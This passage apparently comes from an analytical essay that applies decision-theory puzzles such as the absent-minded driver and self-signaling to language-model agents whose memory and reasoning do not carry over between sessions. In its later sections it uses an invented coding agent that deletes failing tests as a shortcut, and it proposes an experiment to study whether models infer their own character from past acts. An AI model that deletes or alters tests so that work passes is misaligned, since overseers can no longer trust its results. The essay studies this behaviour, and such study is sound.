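The driver's paradox arises because he makes a plan in one place and reviews it in another. With a trained model, the developer makes the plan. Conitzer observes that a designer can bind an agent to a policy in advance and has little reason not to. A developer who has worked out that each copy should act with probability 1/10 can program the copies to do so.

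This does not fully resolve the paradox for language models, because they often reason about a decision before making it. A model may learn a good policy in training and then reason its way into abandoning it. In the driver's case, a model that combined visit-weighted beliefs with evidential decision theory would do this.

The developer's point of view is also less decisive when copies work for different people. Conitzer imagines two self-driving cars of the same make that meet on the road, each acting for its owner. Each does better by driving aggressively, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both drove defensively. Because they run the same algorithm, each can be sure the other will make the same choice, so it may seem that each should drive defensively. A causal decision theorist would reply that one car's choice has no effect on the other's.

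Functional decision theory, a relative of Wei Dai's policy-first approach, accounts for such logical links between decisions. It also generally requires agents to act as they would have committed themselves to act. Conitzer thinks this idea may have some merit but objects that it goes too far. He imagines a perfect predictor that pays $100 to anyone who it predicts would do something disastrous for everyone if not paid. According to Conitzer, functional decision theory requires an agent to carry out the disaster even if it learns about the arrangement only after the predictor has refused to pay.

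The cars' owners have different interests, so the cars do not share a goal as the selves in the driver's problem do. A developer may have to decide where one agent ends and another begins. Conitzer suggests that if a system erases its memory when it starts to serve a new user, we may think of it as more than one agent.

### Why training can settle for less

Developers often train agents through reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a high payoff. A simple version, which credits every action in an attempt with the final payoff, works well on the absent-minded driver problem.

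Let p again be the probability that he continues. For each attempt, the method adds payoff/p for every time he continued and subtracts payoff/(1 − p) for every time he exited. Attempts that end at the first exit pay nothing and have no effect. The average contributions of the others are

| Destination | Probability | Payoff | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | p(1 − p) | 4 | 4(1 − p) − 4p |
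| Motel | p² | 1 | 2p |

These add up to 4 − 6p, the slope of the expected payoff the driver calculates in the bar. Training therefore raises p when it is below 2/3 and lowers it when it is above. It settles at the best plan, p = 2/3, without using any belief about which intersection the driver is at.

However, if the developer averaged the final payoff over decisions instead of trips, longer trips would count twice. The policy with the highest average would then be to continue with probability 0.53, which earns less per trip on average than the best policy.

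Even with correct averaging, training can get stuck, because the agent's stable plans are exactly the points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum. Suppose an agent saves its notes in folder A or B at the end of one session and has time to check only one folder in the next. Folder B works better, so the agent gets 2 if both sessions use B, 1 if both use A, and 0 if they use different folders. This is the numbered version of the question asked twice, because the agent knows whether it is saving or looking.

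Let x be the probability that it saves in B, and y the probability that it looks there. Its expected payoff is

U(x, y) = (1 − x)(1 − y) + 2xy

The slope is 3y − 1 in the x direction and 3x − 1 in the y direction. If the agent starts out using B one time in ten in each session, both slopes are negative. Saving in B then earns 0.2 on average, because the next session usually looks in A, while saving in A earns 0.9. Both sessions use B in only one attempt in a hundred, too rarely to outweigh the failures, so training makes both sessions less likely to use B. A program that climbs this slope ends with both sessions using A whenever x + y starts below 2/3, which happens two times in nine if it picks its starting point at random.

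A language model starts with habits from the text it learned from. If most people keep notes in something like folder A, the model will probably start with a similar location. A developer can avoid the problem by specifying both where the agent saves notes and where it looks for them. The memory tool does this by providing a standard directory and instructing the agent to check it before doing anything else and to record progress there.

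It is less certain how far the theory of stable plans applies to large language models. The theory assumes that the probabilities at each information set can be adjusted separately. A language model uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in every context, so a change that affects saving may also affect looking. In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues tested their algorithms only on problems small enough to write out as full decision trees, and left larger ones to future work. Shared weights might help a model find the better plan, but they do not guarantee it. For example, if sharing weights forced x and y to be equal, an agent that started with both at one in ten would still end up using A.

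Two contexts are also rarely identical word for word. A different date or user's name formally puts the copies in different information sets. They may still behave alike because the difference doesn't affect their decisions, as in Conitzer's story of Beauty in white and black rooms. An evidential agent would then treat its choice in one context as evidence about its choices in others, which can lead it to accept a losing set of bets.

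### Acts without motives

In the cases so far, the agent does not know what it did or where it is. A language model can also resemble Bénabou and Tirole's smoker, who remembers what she did but not her state of mind at the time. This is only an analogy, because a model that no longer has access to its earlier reasoning may never have felt a temptation.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, as it stood in June 2026, the messages and answers from each step carry over to the next, but the reasoning does not. Anthropic's API keeps earlier reasoning by default for recent models, including Claude Opus from version 4.5 and Claude Sonnet from version 4.6. For older models, it removes the reasoning from previous turns but keeps reasoning available while the model is waiting for a tool's result.

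Even a recent model can lose its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface for some of the newest models checks whether a developer has altered the text that came before a piece of reasoning. If so, it returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have that reasoning removed. In that case, the model responds without that reasoning or any that came later in the conversation. Removing reasoning can make the model produce significantly more text, perhaps because it has to work some things out again.

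Suppose a coding agent reads in its transcript that it deleted a failing test. As an invented example, say that one version of the agent in five is prone to shortcuts and deletes failing tests half the time. A careful version deletes a failing test only if the test is obsolete, which is true one time in ten. If the agent does not know which version it is, the probability that it is prone to shortcuts rises from 0.20 to

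0.2 · 0.5 / (0.2 · 0.5 + 0.8 · 0.1) = 0.56

If the agent could also read in its earlier reasoning that the test was obsolete, and if both versions always delete obsolete tests, the probability would stay at 0.20. The reasoning plays the same role as a memory that the smoker's afternoon was hard. Without it, the agent can judge itself only by what it did.

The strength of that excuse depends on how reliable the record is. Anthropic's interface uses cryptographic signatures to detect changes to stored reasoning, so a developer cannot rewrite it without detection. A signature does not establish that the reasoning was complete or accurate when the model wrote it. An agent may also write its reasons in a memory file, and the memory tool's instructions suggest recording thoughts as well as progress, but the file contains only the reasons the agent chose to pass on in the earlier session.

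### Where the analogy breaks

Unlike the smoker, who can be sure that she smoked, a language model agent may find acts in its transcript that it never performed. The model usually receives the whole conversation again at each turn, and the program that sends it may have changed the earlier turns. Anthropic acknowledges that developers sometimes have legitimate reasons to do this. A conversation may also pass from one model to another. An agent that knew this would have less reason to draw conclusions about itself from the acts in its transcript.

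The theory of self-reputation also requires a lasting type that the agent does not know for certain. AI agents fit this requirement better. A model's weights normally stay the same between sessions, so it may have a lasting tendency to take shortcuts, and it may not be able to describe that tendency accurately. But its behavior also depends heavily on its instructions. If the agent was told to work quickly, a deleted test would reveal more about those instructions than about the agent.

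Present bias is harder to find in these agents. If training rewards an agent for the result of a whole project and counts all sessions equally, the agent has the same goal in every session and no reason to manipulate what it will believe about itself in the next one. Strotz showed that discounting at a constant rate does not cause later selves to abandon a plan, so such discounting would not change this.

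Suppose training rewards each session only for its own result. A session might then leave problems for the next one, which looks like present bias. But it would have no incentive to influence what the next session concludes about the agent. The smoker protects her reputation because she cares about Sunday, though not enough to resist if her reputation weren't at stake. For an agent to behave similarly, each session would have to give later results some weight, but less than the later sessions do themselves.

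The agent must also have something to lose from a bad opinion of itself. The smoker does, because a bad opinion of her willpower stops her from trying again. Suppose that reading about its own shortcut lowers an agent's chance of working carefully in the next session from 90 to 60 percent. If careful work is worth 5 and the shortcut saves 1, the shortcut loses an expected 1.5 in later work and is a bad choice for the project as a whole. Training on whole projects could then discourage the shortcut, even if the agent had no wish to think well of itself.

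However, this deterrent would probably not last. The same training would reward the next session for working carefully whatever it found in the transcript. Once it had learned to do so, a shortcut in the transcript would no longer change how it worked, so the earlier session would have no reputation to protect. The smoker's deterrent doesn't disappear this way, because her Sunday self prefers to smoke when she expects to fail.

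A model that takes one shortcut in a transcript may take another because it has drawn a conclusion about itself. But language models learn by predicting how a text continues, so it may only be carrying on a pattern. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could save a transcript that contains a shortcut and run the same model from that point many times, with and without the earlier reasoning, which would show that the shortcut had a good excuse. In other runs, the experimenter could tell the model that a different agent had written the earlier turns.

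If the model judges itself by its past acts, removing the reasoning that excused them should lead to more shortcuts when it believes the acts were its own, and have less effect when it believes they were someone else's. If it only continues the pattern, it should matter less whose acts they were. The experimenter would have to replace the removed reasoning with neutral text of the same length, since having extra text to read might itself affect the model. Even a clear result would be evidence only about the later self's inference. Self-signaling also requires the earlier self to act differently because it expects that inference, so the experimenter would have to tell some agents, before they act, that their reasoning will not be kept.
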